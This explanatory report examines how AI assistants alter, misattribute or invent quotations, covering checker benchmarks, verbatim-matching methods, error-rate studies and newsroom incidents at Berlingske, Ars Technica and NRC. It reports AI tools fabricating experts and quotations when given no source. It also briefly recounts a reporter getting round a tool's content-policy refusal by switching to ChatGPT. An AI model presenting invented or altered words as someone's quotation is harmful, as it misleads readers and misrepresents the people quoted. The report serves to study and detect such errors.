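A good summary contains few unsupported claims, so a checker that approved everything would look accurate. Researchers often use *balanced accuracy* instead, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. *HalluGuard* (2025), a paper on small checking models, gives the formula:

$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

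$TP$ is the number of supported claims the checker passes, and $FN$ is the number it wrongly rejects. $TN$ is the number of unsupported claims it rejects, and $FP$ is the number it wrongly passes. A checker that approves every claim scores 50%, and one that decides by coin toss scores 50% on average.

Tamber and colleagues tested checkers on four collections of summaries. The hardest, *FaithBench* (2024), contains only difficult cases from summaries by ten models. A broader test, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 datasets of claims that people have labelled supported or unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, ran their company's checker on all 29,320 of the LLM-AggreFact test claims. The checker sends questions to several models and weighs their answers.

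| Test | Checker | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four collections of summaries, average | GPT-4o | 77.4% |
| FaithBench alone | o3-mini | 68.8% |
| FaithBench, with marked examples in the prompt | o3-mini | 84.0% |
| LLM-AggreFact, average of 11 datasets | GauntletScore | 79.5% |
| LLM-AggreFact, full-length news articles | GauntletScore | 76.5% |
| LLM-AggreFact, ExpertQA dataset | GauntletScore | 60.0% |

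The marked examples were nine other summaries of the same article, in which people had already labelled the errors. A newsroom wouldn't have those for a speech given that morning.

GauntletScore had the highest average on LLM-AggreFact as of mid-November 2026, but it led the next system by less than a tenth of a point. The six highest-ranked systems on the public leaderboard scored only 64% to 68% on full-length news articles, the part of the test most like summarizing the news.

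An average also doesn't show which mistakes a checker makes. Two of the models inside GauntletScore, used alone, each passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 claims, five of them unsupported. A checker with those rates would catch about three of the five and wrongly flag about ten supported claims, so roughly three out of four flags would be wrong. Editors who keep getting wrong flags may start to ignore them.

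Some of the checkers' apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected the labels and set aside the ambiguous examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76 to 86 out of 100. But they reviewed a label by hand only if at least one of four models had disagreed with it. The corrections were therefore likely to favour models, and the improvement probably overstates how well the checkers had done.

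Newer language-model judges can agree closely with people. *DocScope* (2026), a test of understanding long documents, compared several judges' ratings with human labels of factual consistency. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.88 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.79. The human labellers agreed with one another at only 0.61 on a similar scale, so some of the remaining disagreement may be about cases that people would dispute too.

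### How a false quotation passes

These accuracy figures measure how well checkers recognize unsupported content, not whether they can tell a quotation from a paraphrase. An entailment checker should give a high score to the reworded version of the mayor's tax promise, "I won't put property taxes up this year unless the province reduces our grant," because her real sentence entails its content. That score would be correct if the summary had no quotation marks, but the checker has no separate test for summaries that do.

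The quotation marks may disappear before scoring begins. A program that splits summaries into claims could reduce the false quotation to "The mayor will not raise property taxes this year unless the province reduces the city's grant." No checker could detect from that claim that the summary had presented those words as hers. Keeping "The mayor said" in the claim would help a checker verify the attribution, but not whether she used those exact words.

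Benchmarks give developers little reason to fix this. Seo and colleagues removed claims that closely repeated the source because they were too easy to check. That makes sense in a test of meaning, but near copies of quotations do need checking, since one changed word can make a quotation false.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, use "quotation errors" to mean academic citations that misstate the cited paper, rather than errors in quoted wording. They label each citing sentence by whether the cited paper supports it, contradicts it or doesn't provide enough information. A sentence that reported the finding correctly but included an invented quotation would still count as supported.

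Entailment checkers can still catch false quotations that also get the meaning wrong. Given the text of Poilievre's April speech, a good checker should flag the false quotation, because he proposed a petition and did not demand that the defectors resign that night. It would be much less likely to flag the quotation if the AI tool had summarized his proposal correctly and put the summary in quotation marks.

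### Searching for the exact words

Checking the wording doesn't require a language model. A verbatim match can work in five steps:

1. Extract the words between quotation marks, and nothing else. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for checking legal citations, gives the example of a sentence that describes a court's reasoning at length but quotes only "critical factor". Only those two words have to appear in the court's opinion.
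2. Normalize the quotation and the source, so that trivial differences don't matter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, convert both to lower case, make curly and straight quotation marks the same, treat all dashes alike and reduce repeated spaces to one.
3. Search the source for the whole quotation. If it is there, report an exact match, and note whether the match needed normalization.
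4. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there and search for the pieces in order. If they are all there, report an elided match.
5. Otherwise, report that the quotation is absent.

The legal benchmark excludes bracketed words such as "[W]here" from the search because the writer has changed them. An ellipsis can stand only for omitted words, so every other visible word must still match.

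Small decisions in these rules can let errors through. When Zhang and colleagues check a quotation with an ellipsis, they ignore any piece shorter than ten characters, as long as at least two longer pieces remain. A model could therefore insert an invented "never" between two ellipses, and the quotation would still pass. Their rule also doesn't limit how far apart the pieces can be. The BBC's edit of Trump's speech, which joined passages more than 50 minutes apart, would count as an elided match if an ellipsis marked the join.

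The same search rejects changes that many editors allow. If a reporter at the Times removes an "um" from the middle of a sentence without an ellipsis, the quotation no longer matches the transcript. A newsroom would need to write its own quotation rules into the program, for example by deleting every "um" from both texts before the search.

*TimeStampEval* (2025) describes matching quotations from the official record of the US Congress to automatic transcripts of the recordings. Exact matching failed because the two versions differ slightly and because models made further changes, such as replacing "will not" with "won't", even when told to quote verbatim. The paper recommends fuzzy matching, which accepts a passage that is similar enough.

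However, similarity is a poor guide to whether a quotation is fair. If a model drops "not" from the mayor's tax promise, it reverses the promise but keeps 13 of her 14 words in the right order. A program that accepts any match above 90% would approve the quotation. Fuzzy matching is safer for finding the closest passage and showing an editor the differences than for approving quotations.

### The Unite quotation under both checks

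In May 2025 the BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search assistant, why Birmingham's bin men had gone on strike. The answer's "Key Quotes" section included a remark by Sharon Graham, general secretary of the trade union Unite. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the main report on the study behind the toolkit, compares it with the remark in the BBC article Perplexity cited.

| In the BBC article | In Perplexity's answer |
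|---|---|
| "The bottom line is that" | (left out) |
| "our members" | "Our members" |
| "can't afford to have" | "cannot withstand" |
| "savage pay cuts" | "drastic pay reductions" |
| "of up to £8,000" | "of up to £8,000" |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" |

The verbatim-match program marks the full quotation as absent because it isn't in the article, before or after normalization, and contains no ellipsis. The program would give the same result for another "key quote" in the answer, attributed to a council spokesperson, which the BBC could not find anywhere and Perplexity appears to have made up.

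Comparing the words shows that Graham's quotation was altered rather than fabricated. Seven of the 14 words in Perplexity's version appear in the original in the same order, and the longest shared run is four words, "of up to £8,000". Treating "cannot" and "can't" as the same word would raise the number of matching words to eight.

Perplexity's version would be harder for an entailment checker to judge, because it has the right speaker, workers and sum of money, and it keeps her main point that they can't bear the loss. Many checkers would probably pass it. Without the quotation marks, it would be close to an acceptable paraphrase.

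Replacing "savage" with "drastic" changes the tone more than the facts. Both words mean that the cuts are large, but by calling them "savage", Graham also accused the council of cruelty. Perplexity's version makes her sound calmer than she was. A union leader chooses a word like "savage" deliberately, so a profile of her or a study of how the two sides talked would be wrong to rely on "drastic".

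Replacing "mitigation" with "compensation" is a more serious change. Mitigation could mean anything that softens the cut, such as phasing it in over several years or moving the workers to other jobs at their old pay, while compensation usually means a payment for the loss. Suppose the council offered to phase in the cut but refused to pay anything for it. In Perplexity's version, Graham's members could not manage under that offer because they would get no compensation, but her actual remark leaves this open because phasing in the cut is a form of mitigation.

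A strict entailment check should therefore reject the new quotation, since it makes a stronger claim than the original. A real checker might not, depending on how much weight it gives one word in an otherwise accurate sentence. Most readers probably wouldn't notice the change, but someone negotiating with the union should.

### Real words that mislead

Checking only whether a quote's words appear in the source would have missed another error in the same study. In an answer about the minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, ChatGPT attributed the words "balanced and fair" to President Volodymyr Zelensky. The source attributed them to Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister. The EBU evaluators caught the error because they had to check who said the words as well as whether they were correct.

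A meaning check can also miss a statement attributed to the wrong speaker if it only tests whether the source contains the idea. *VeriTrail* (2025), which describes a method for tracing unsupported claims, gives its checking model an explicit rule about this. To support the claim that John highlights the importance of clear communication, a passage must show that John highlighted it, not merely say that communication is important.

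The clipped tax promise, "I will not raise property taxes this year," is harder to catch because the words and the speaker are both correct. A search that stops once it finds those words misses the condition that follows them.

Song, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, tried to detect a related fault, headline quotations that use a speaker's words out of context, so that no quotation in the article has the same meaning. They trained a model to represent quotations by meaning and used it to compare the headline with the article. This could catch a headline that clipped the mayor's promise if the article quoted it in full, but not if the article clipped it too, because there would be no full quotation to compare the headline with.

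Zhang and colleagues measured how often exact quotations fail to support the claims they are attached to. They asked 14 models 222 medical questions, gave them sections of clinical guidelines and told them to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of its claims. GPT-5.4 attached verbatim quotations at almost the same rate, and its quotations fully supported 76% of its claims.

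In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be advised about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but didn't mention when to start. Most of the shortfall came from additions like this. When Zhang and colleagues had another model look for better evidence in the same guideline sections, the share of supported claims rose to 85%, so Claude Opus 5 had often quoted too little of the source rather than made something up.

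Those quotations accompanied medical advice, not reports of what someone said, and an incomplete quotation isn't necessarily out of context. But a news summary can mislead in the same way. If it says the mayor blamed the drivers for the new timetable's problems and then quotes her saying "the drivers", the quotation is exact but doesn't support the claim.

### A check in four parts

A program that checks quotations needs to test the wording, the speaker, the context and the meaning separately, because each test finds errors that the others may miss.

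| Part | What the program does | Error it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | Searches the source for the quoted words | The Unite quotation | Very little computing, but it needs an accurate transcript |
| Speaker | Finds out who said the matching words | "Balanced and fair", attributed to Zelensky | A transcript with names, and often a model to read it |
| Context | Compares the quotation alone with the passage around it | The clipped tax promise | A model reading a longer passage, and an editor for doubtful cases |
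| Meaning | Checks the reporter's own words against the source | "Admitted" where the mayor only "said" | At least one model judgement per claim, and false alarms |

The string search should come first because it takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and locates the words in the source, which the speaker and context checks require. A quotation that fails the search may still be a fair paraphrase. The meaning check can assess that, but passing it doesn't make the quotation marks accurate.

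The speaker check is easy when a transcript labels every speaker. In continuous text, a program has to work out who is talking. *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2024) reports that a large Llama 3 model made only three mistakes on 1,442 quotations by major and intermediate characters in fiction. News may be harder, because articles also quote documents and minor figures, and one person may repeat what another said. *DirectQuote* (2021), a dataset of quotations in news articles, leaves out quotations inside other quotations, so a checker trained only on such data would have no examples of, say, a mayor quoting her predecessor.

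The context and meaning checks take longer because a model has to read and judge. In *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (2026), a model checked its own analysis of interview transcripts of 8,000 to 13,000 words, which increased the running time by about 35%. This is only a rough guide because the model was checking themes and how often they occurred, and checking each quotation could take more or less time.

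Checking claims with cheap models first saves some money. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two cheap models settled 20% of the claims because both were confident that the source supported them, and 98.7% of those judgments were correct. The other 80% needed a slower, more expensive model.

Someone also has to decide how much of the source the context check should read. The condition on the mayor's tax promise is in the same sentence, so reading that sentence to the end would be enough. To understand Frederick Price's remark about his mansion, a viewer had to know that he was speaking as an imaginary man, and a program that read one sentence either side might have missed this. Reading the whole sermon would be safer but slower, and the model could still miss the clue.

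An editor can read the passage instead, but checking fifty quotations would take more than three hours at the pace of Seo and colleagues' annotators, who spent about four minutes on each difficult example. An editor who can't check them all could start with the quotations that make an accusation or a promise, even if the string search has found every word.

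## How often models alter or invent quotations

Published tests of how accurately models quote have found anything from no errors in 1,065 quotations to errors in all eight. The models, source texts and instructions differed between tests, so nobody can give a single error rate.

### News answers in 14 languages

The largest test on news is the EBU and BBC study in which Perplexity reworded the Unite leader's remark. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers. For quotations, they checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. They counted a problem as significant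 if it could materially mislead a reader.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with quotation. Gemini had the highest rate, at 20% of its 290 answers, and Copilot had the lowest, at 4% of 190. From these figures, the combined rate for ChatGPT and Perplexity works out to about one in ten. Copilot also quoted least often, in 28% of its answers compared with Perplexity's 46%. If it also used fewer quotations per answer, that alone would lower its rate.

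Among answers that quoted someone, 12% had at least one seriously wrong quotation. An answer with five quotations counts once, whether one or all five are wrong. Most answers quoted nobody, so someone who asked the assistants a news question had roughly a 5% chance of getting an answer with a seriously wrong quotation.

The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* sorts the failures into four types.

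| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The source contains no such quotation. | Gemini wrote that Viktor Orbán "is described as" Putin's "bridgehead in the EU". The German broadcaster ZDF could not find the phrase in the cited source. |
| Altered | The speaker said something similar. | ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." |
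| Misattributed | The answer names the wrong speaker or describes the speaker misleadingly. | Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes without saying that this was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. |
| Badly signposted | The answer copies someone's words without making clear that it is quoting. | Perplexity left out the quotation marks that would have separated copied words from paraphrase in another answer about Zelensky's clothes. The evaluator at NPR said this could count as plagiarism. |

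The last type presents real quotations as paraphrase, the reverse of the usual error. The 12% figure may leave out many such cases, because the journalists rated the words and the speaker, and they may not have seen an answer without quotation marks as quoting anyone.

The Trudeau quotation probably came from journalists' reports. Radio-Canada's evaluator noted that several outlets had reported him denouncing a "stupid" trade war, with only the word "stupid" in quotation marks. ChatGPT seems to have extended the quotation to include "trade war", which was the journalists' phrase.

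Some altered quotations change the meaning much more. In an answer about Türkiye and the European Union, Perplexity ended a quotation with "EU membership criteria remain unmet". The European Parliament had said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". The change turned a rule for every candidate into a claim that Türkiye has failed to meet it.

The broadcasters have a stake in the findings, since they want AI companies to treat their reporting with more care and regulators to step in. That matters less for quotations than for their ratings of context or tone, because anyone can compare a quotation with its source. But the journalists still had to decide which mismatches were significant, and people at the 22 organizations may have used different standards.

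The products are also out of date. ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered users no choice of model and the study doesn't identify the models they used. The EBU published the results in October 2025 and does not appear to have repeated the test in 2026. The 12% figure therefore applies to free assistants in mid-2025, which had to find a source on the web as well as quote it correctly.

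The BBC's own earlier study, from February 2025, reported a similar figure, with 13% of the quotations the assistants took from BBC articles either changed or absent from the article. Comparing the two figures is of little use for judging progress, because the BBC counted quotations instead of answers, included changes that might not mislead anyone, and used paid versions of most of the assistants.

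The two rounds of BBC ratings offer a slightly better comparison, although they cover accuracy errors of all kinds. The share of answers with significant errors fell from 31% to 25% in about six months. Much of the improvement came from Gemini, whose rate fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

### When models have the text and orders to copy it

Models quote much more accurately when they are given the source and told to quote it exactly. In their September 2026 test on clinical guidelines, Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models this instruction and searched the cited section for each quotation. Eleven of the models attached a verbatim quotation to more than 90% of their claims. Of the 8,566 quotations from those eleven models, about 120 (1.4%) failed the search. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, and all 682 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's matched the source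 character for character.

The other three models were small and had the same instruction. GPT-4.1 mini's quotations passed 66% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5's 69% and GLM-4.7-Flash's 79%. The search would reject an invented quotation, but it would also reject one with a single changed word, or a correct one that the model had credited to the wrong section.

The researchers call this set-up close to a best case for the models. Guidelines are edited prose, so they contain no false starts that a model might tidy. The researchers wrote the questions from the guidelines, so the answers were in the text, and they asked for short quotations.

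Verbatim quotations did not always support the claims they accompanied, as the 37% figure for Claude Opus 5 showed. Most of that shortfall came from quoting too little, and outright misrepresentation was much rarer. Across all 14 models, 7,049 claims came with at least one verbatim quotation. The judging model found that the quotations contradicted only two of these claims, and that 293, about 4%, overstated the strength of a recommendation, for example by turning "should" into "must". For Claude Opus 5 the share was 6%. In a news summary, the same error would present a politician's advice as a demand, even though the summary also quoted her milder words.

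A different model might have judged some of those claims differently. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims (0.86 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). When another model judged all the claims again, its agreement with DeepSeek was only 0.65.

### When the instruction leaves it open

A model may not copy exactly unless the instruction requires it. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, by Kuanlin Chen and Cheng-En Ou, shows how much models differ without that requirement. In their June 2026 test, they asked models only for concerns drawn from the parent's own words. The test used ten interviews that GPT-5.4 had invented and two special education teachers had found realistic. The table compares some of the results with those from the guideline test.

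| Test | Model | Quotations | Verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, told to copy exactly | Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 100% |
| Guidelines, told to copy exactly | GPT-5.4 | 960 | 97% |
| Guidelines, told to copy exactly | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 69% |
| Interviews, not told to | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40 | 95% |
| Interviews, not told to | Llama 4 Maverick | 36 | 94% |
| Interviews, not told to | GPT-5.4 | 32 | 47% |
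| Interviews, not told to | Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 41% |

GPT-5.4 is the only model in both tests, and its rate of exact quotation in the interviews was half its rate in the guidelines. Part of the gap comes from different counting rules. Zhang and colleagues ignored differences in case and minor symbols in the guideline test, while Chen and Ou ignored differences in spacing but not punctuation in the interview test. Even when punctuation is ignored, 13 of GPT-5.4's 32 interview quotations had different words from the source, compared with about one in 40 in the guideline test.

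The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.4 copies when told to and otherwise takes "the parent's own words" to allow tidying. This is plausible, since a person given the same request might also cut the hesitations. Chen and Ou similarly read their results as a sign of how each model interprets the instruction.

But the tests differ in too many other ways to prove that the instruction lowered the rate. One used English and the other Traditional Chinese. A guideline contains finished sentences to copy, while a parent in an interview may start a sentence three times. The interview test also had the models fill in a form with several other fields, so the quotation was a small part of the task. Any of these differences could have lowered the rate even if the instruction had no effect.

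Models don't always need an explicit instruction to quote exactly, and they don't always follow one. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick copied almost everything without such an instruction, while Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly a third of its quotations wrong despite having one. Zhang and colleagues changed their prompt to tell models to support every point of a claim. This improved the support for most models' claims but left the rate of verbatim quotation about the same, as expected, since the original prompt already asked for exact copying. Nobody has yet tested the same models on the same interviews with and without an instruction to quote exactly.

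Training examples can partly replace instructions. Chen and Ou trained Breeze-7B, a small model that can run on a school's own computer, on 582 interviews with completed forms. The original 15 of those forms, which teachers had corrected, contained only exact quotations. Training raised the model's verbatim rate from 25% to 81%, and the rate was 87% on a further 55 interviews. The prompt stayed the same, so the model must have learned to quote exactly from the examples.

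### Quotations in interview research

Researchers who interview people do much the same work as someone summarizing a speech. They sort what people said into themes and illustrate each theme with quotations, and some now use language models for both steps. Because their transcripts record people talking, their results are more relevant to speeches than tests on guidelines are, but the studies are small and used old models.

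The worst result in this field comes from a 2024 test of Microsoft's Copilot by Jowsey and colleagues. De Paoli (2025) summarizes the test in order to dispute it in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* Jowsey and colleagues gave Copilot a whole set of interviews and focus groups about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder. Copilot's analysis included eight quotations, of which seven were fabricated and one was modified. The researchers who collected the interviews had published 60 quotations from them, of which 57 were verbatim.

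De Paoli blames the set-up, in which Copilot received every transcript at once and a long prompt asking for all the stages of the analysis together. He repeated the work on the same interviews with GPT-4o, giving it one transcript at a time and asking for one step at a time. GPT-4o produced 273 quotations. He looked for 21 of them in the transcripts and found them all.

He counts all 21 as verbatim, but says that GPT-4o shortened four of them with an ellipsis. The example he prints has no ellipsis. A practitioner had complained that the service wants parents to come to group therapy but never has any childcare or cover for school holidays, and that this was a basic thing to provide. GPT-4o cut the middle of the remark without marking the gap, so the quotation now reads "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", which taken literally means that no childcare is needed.

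De Paoli considers this kind of tightening normal in academic writing. It might be if an ellipsis marked the cut, although an editor would still want the missing words restored. If GPT-4o left the other three cuts unmarked too, 17 of the 21 quotations (81%) were strictly verbatim. The sample is also too small to rule out fabrications among the unchecked quotations. Even if one in ten of the 273 quotations had been fabricated, a random sample of 21 would have missed all of them about 10% of the time.

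His rerun makes it hard to treat the Copilot result as a fact about language models in general. But it doesn't show which of his changes helped, because he used a different model more than a year later, with shorter inputs and simpler prompts.

Parkington, Teferra and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, held more of these factors constant. They had GPT-4o pick out excerpts from interviews with 20 healthcare workers who had tried a virtual reality simulation. They did this twice with the same prompts, but the second time they also let the model consult a well-known guide to analysing interviews.

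Without the guide, GPT-4o returned 417 excerpts and made only a few minor changes to their wording. It replaced hesitations with an ellipsis in three excerpts and dropped filler words without marking the omission in five. Most newsrooms outside the Associated Press would accept those changes. A more serious fault was that 11 excerpts contained only the interviewer's words. If a summary had attributed those words to the interviewee, a search of the transcript would have found them even though the attribution was false.

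With the guide, GPT-4o returned 251 excerpts, and 68 of them (27%) were interpretive summaries instead of the person's words. This is very close to what happened with the Poilievre quotation. Parkington and colleagues report no such summaries from the run without the guide. The guide is about finding meaning in what people say, so it may have encouraged the model to interpret when it should have copied, but the researchers did not test this. Their result does show that a change with no obvious connection to quoting can greatly affect it.

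### AI-written text inside newspaper quotations

Tests like these measure what models produce before an editor has looked at it. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) examined published articles instead. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had put online in the summer of 2025 and ran them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram labelled about 9% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated.

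They then ran long quotations through the program separately. Among articles with a quotation long enough to test, 23.9% of those labelled as using AI contained at least one quotation that also looked AI-written, compared with 3.4% of those labelled human-written.

An AI-written quotation can be genuine, so this is not a count of invented quotations. The Calexico Chronicle, a local paper in California, quoted someone calling a grant for school greenery "an important step forward in our efforts". Pangram classified the article as human-written and the quotation as AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think the source probably sent the quotation to the reporter. If so, the newspaper quoted her accurately, and she had let a model write her statement, much as officials have long let press officers write theirs.

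This may be the more common case. In 973 of the 1,376 articles with an AI-looking quotation, the rest of the text was labelled human-written. Some of those labels will be wrong, but many of the quotations probably came from press releases and emails.

A long AI-written quotation could also skew the comparison between the two groups of articles. Pangram labels an article mixed when some parts look human-written and others look AI-written, so the quotation could by itself put an article in the AI group and raise the 23.9%, even if the reporter had written everything else.

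The method would also miss most of the misquotations discussed so far. Pangram is unreliable on short texts, so Russell and colleagues tested only quotations of about 50 words or more. Perplexity's version of the Unite quotation has 14 words. If a model changed one word of a long genuine quotation, the text would still look human-written.

Checking quotations against a transcript is slower but more conclusive. Russell and colleagues reviewed 200 articles by hand, half labelled AI-generated and half labelled human-written. They found at least one factual error in 41 of the 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of the 100 labelled human-written. These counts cover all kinds of factual errors, including wrong dates and statistics. One of the AI-labelled articles, in Florida's Suncoast News, reported on a meeting of a board of commissioners. Most of its quotations resemble what people said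 at the meeting, but their wording does not appear in the transcript.

Russell and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes Pangram, stress that its label does not prove how an article was written. A human reporter with poor notes could have produced the same quotations. Either way, a local paper gave its readers paraphrases of a public meeting in quotation marks, and the error was discovered only because a transcript existed and someone compared the article with it.

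### What nobody has measured well

No good figure exists for how often current models misquote long recorded speeches. The EBU's journalists compared answers with web articles, in which a reporter had already chosen and tidied the quotations. The guideline test used written text. Chen and Ou's invented interviews average about 1,800 Chinese characters, probably less than ten minutes of talk, while an hour-long speech in English has roughly 9,000 words. The real interviews in the other studies are closer to such speeches, but those studies tested only GPT-4o and the 2024 version of Copilot.

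Speeches may be harder to quote accurately. Speakers repeat themselves with small variations, so a model can easily join the start of one version to the end of another. They also leave sentences unfinished, which a model may tidy up. Models have tidied the congressional record even when told to quote verbatim. However, the best models now copy guidelines almost perfectly, and they may do nearly as well with a clean transcript. Nobody has published a test of this.

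Many users would have trouble getting an accurate transcript. All of these studies check a model's quotations against a written text rather than the sound recording. If transcription software drops a "not" and the model copies the result, every test described here would count the quotation as correct.

Out-of-context quotation is even harder to find in the figures. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a reader could verify a claim on the spot, so they showed their judge only the question, the claim and the quotation. If a model supported a claim about the mayor's taxes by quoting her promise without the condition that followed, the judge would see full support. The EBU's journalists did look for missing context, but they rated it for the answer as a whole, so their figures don't show how often an exact quotation misled.

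No study reproduces the Times case, in which a reporter using an AI tool for ordinary work mistook a summary for a quotation. If the tool had no text of the speech to copy from, it was probably far more likely to produce false quotations than any model tested with the text.

A better test would use long speeches whose transcripts people had checked against the recordings. Current models would write ordinary news summaries of the speeches, once with no mention of quotations in the prompt and once with an instruction to copy them exactly. People would then compare every quotation with the recording and the surrounding passage, counting wording errors and meaning errors separately. Reporters should summarize the same speeches on a deadline, so that the test can show whether replacing them with a model makes the quotations worse.

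## How a paraphrase ends up inside quotation marks

The New York Times did not explain how its reporter's AI tool produced the Poilievre quotation. Other writers and editors who published false quotations in 2026 have said more about how their errors happened. They had reasons to present these errors as accidents, so their accounts are weaker evidence than an experiment. But the accounts describe people and tools making such errors together, which most experiments leave out.

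### When the model has no source

In May 2026 the Danish newspaper Berlingske published an article about whether treating water or banning pesticides is the more economical way for a country to get clean drinking water. It quoted three experts. A journalist at another newspaper, Information, then contacted Berlingske about them. Information could not find two of them, and the third, a real researcher, had not spoken to Berlingske, according to Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*.

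The experts came from an AI tool. Tobitt explains in her list of such cases that the tool was supposed to summarize expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but nobody gave it the article, so it made up the results. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs and corrected two other quotations.

A person given that job would ask for the missing article. A language model could do the same, but a likely continuation of a request for expert opinions on drinking water is a set of made-up experts and opinions.

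The model had no remark to paraphrase, so it guessed what an expert would say, and in two cases it guessed the expert too. Such quotations are both believable and worthless because they repeat what people in that position usually say.

According to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026), an outside consultant later checked the reporter's other articles from that year and found small mistakes in four, none related to AI. The consultant found no more errors like those in the water article. This fits the explanation that the missing article caused the problem, but it is hard to judge how strongly it supports that explanation without knowing how often the reporter had used the tool.

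### Two accounts of the Ars Technica quotations

A model can produce a false quotation even when it has seen the source, though people who find the error may suspect that it never did. On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular program for drawing charts. He had rejected a code contribution from what he identified as an AI agent, and a blog in the agent's name had then attacked him. The story attributed quotations to Shambaugh's own blog post about the affair, but the post did not contain them.

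In one of them, he warned that AI agents can "research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces another, about "the boundary between human intent and machine output". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh pointed out that his blog blocks AI agents. He guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool for quotations, and that it had invented plausible ones when it couldn't open the page.

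Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, gave a different account, which Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* prints in full. He was working from bed with Covid and a fever, and tried an experimental tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's post for his outline. The tool refused to process the post because of a policy on content about harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words from that exchange, which went into his outline notes and then into the article. He did not compare it with the post.

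Edwards's account is better evidence because he was describing what he had done, while Shambaugh was guessing before Edwards had explained himself. If Edwards is right, ChatGPT had the whole post, and it didn't matter that the blog blocks AI agents. The quotations are too general to show which account is right, since a model could have written them from the post or from a one-line description of the affair.

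Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the quotations fabricated, while Edwards called them a paraphrase. Both could be right, because a model can take ideas from a source and invent the wording. Edwards says he asked ChatGPT about a refusal and did not ask it for quotations. ChatGPT could reasonably have answered by restating parts of the post, and the restatement became a misquotation only when Edwards treated it as Shambaugh's own words.

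### When a summary becomes notes

A reporter's notes often mix exact words with shorthand, and she can usually tell them apart because she heard the speaker. She can't rely on that memory when a model wrote the notes. Suppose a model condenses the mayor's remarks about the bus timetable to "We let our drivers down, because they heard about it far too late." This is a fair summary, but it is written in the mayor's voice. If the reporter finds the line under the mayor's name a day later, she may well put quotation marks around it, if the model hasn't already.

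Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, gave this kind of explanation in March 2026. In an investigation for NRC, the journalist Menno van den Bos had found quotations he could not verify in 15 of the 53 posts on Vandermeersch's blog about journalism. Vandermeersch said that he had summarized reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, then worked from the summaries, assuming they were accurate. He wrote that he should have presented the words as paraphrases, and that some of them reflected his own interpretation. According to Tobitt, Vandermeersch had also noticed AI-generated quotations in two of his articles in late 2025 and left them uncorrected.

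One of the people he misquoted rejects this explanation in her Columbia Journalism Review article *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). He had quoted her and seven other commentators in a post about a special issue of the magazine. According to the article, none of them made such remarks in the issue, and van den Bos couldn't find the quotations anywhere else. She searched for an occasion when she might have talked about "immersive knowledge" but found none, and she argues that nobody can paraphrase words that do not exist.

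For that post, the objection is convincing. Removing the quotation marks would not have helped, because it would also have been false to report that she had said something similar. Vandermeersch explained why he trusted the words but not where they came from. His tools may not have had the text of the special issue, as at Berlingske, or they may have had it and added people who seemed likely to comment. Some of the other 14 posts may contain real paraphrases, so the 15 should not all count as the same error.

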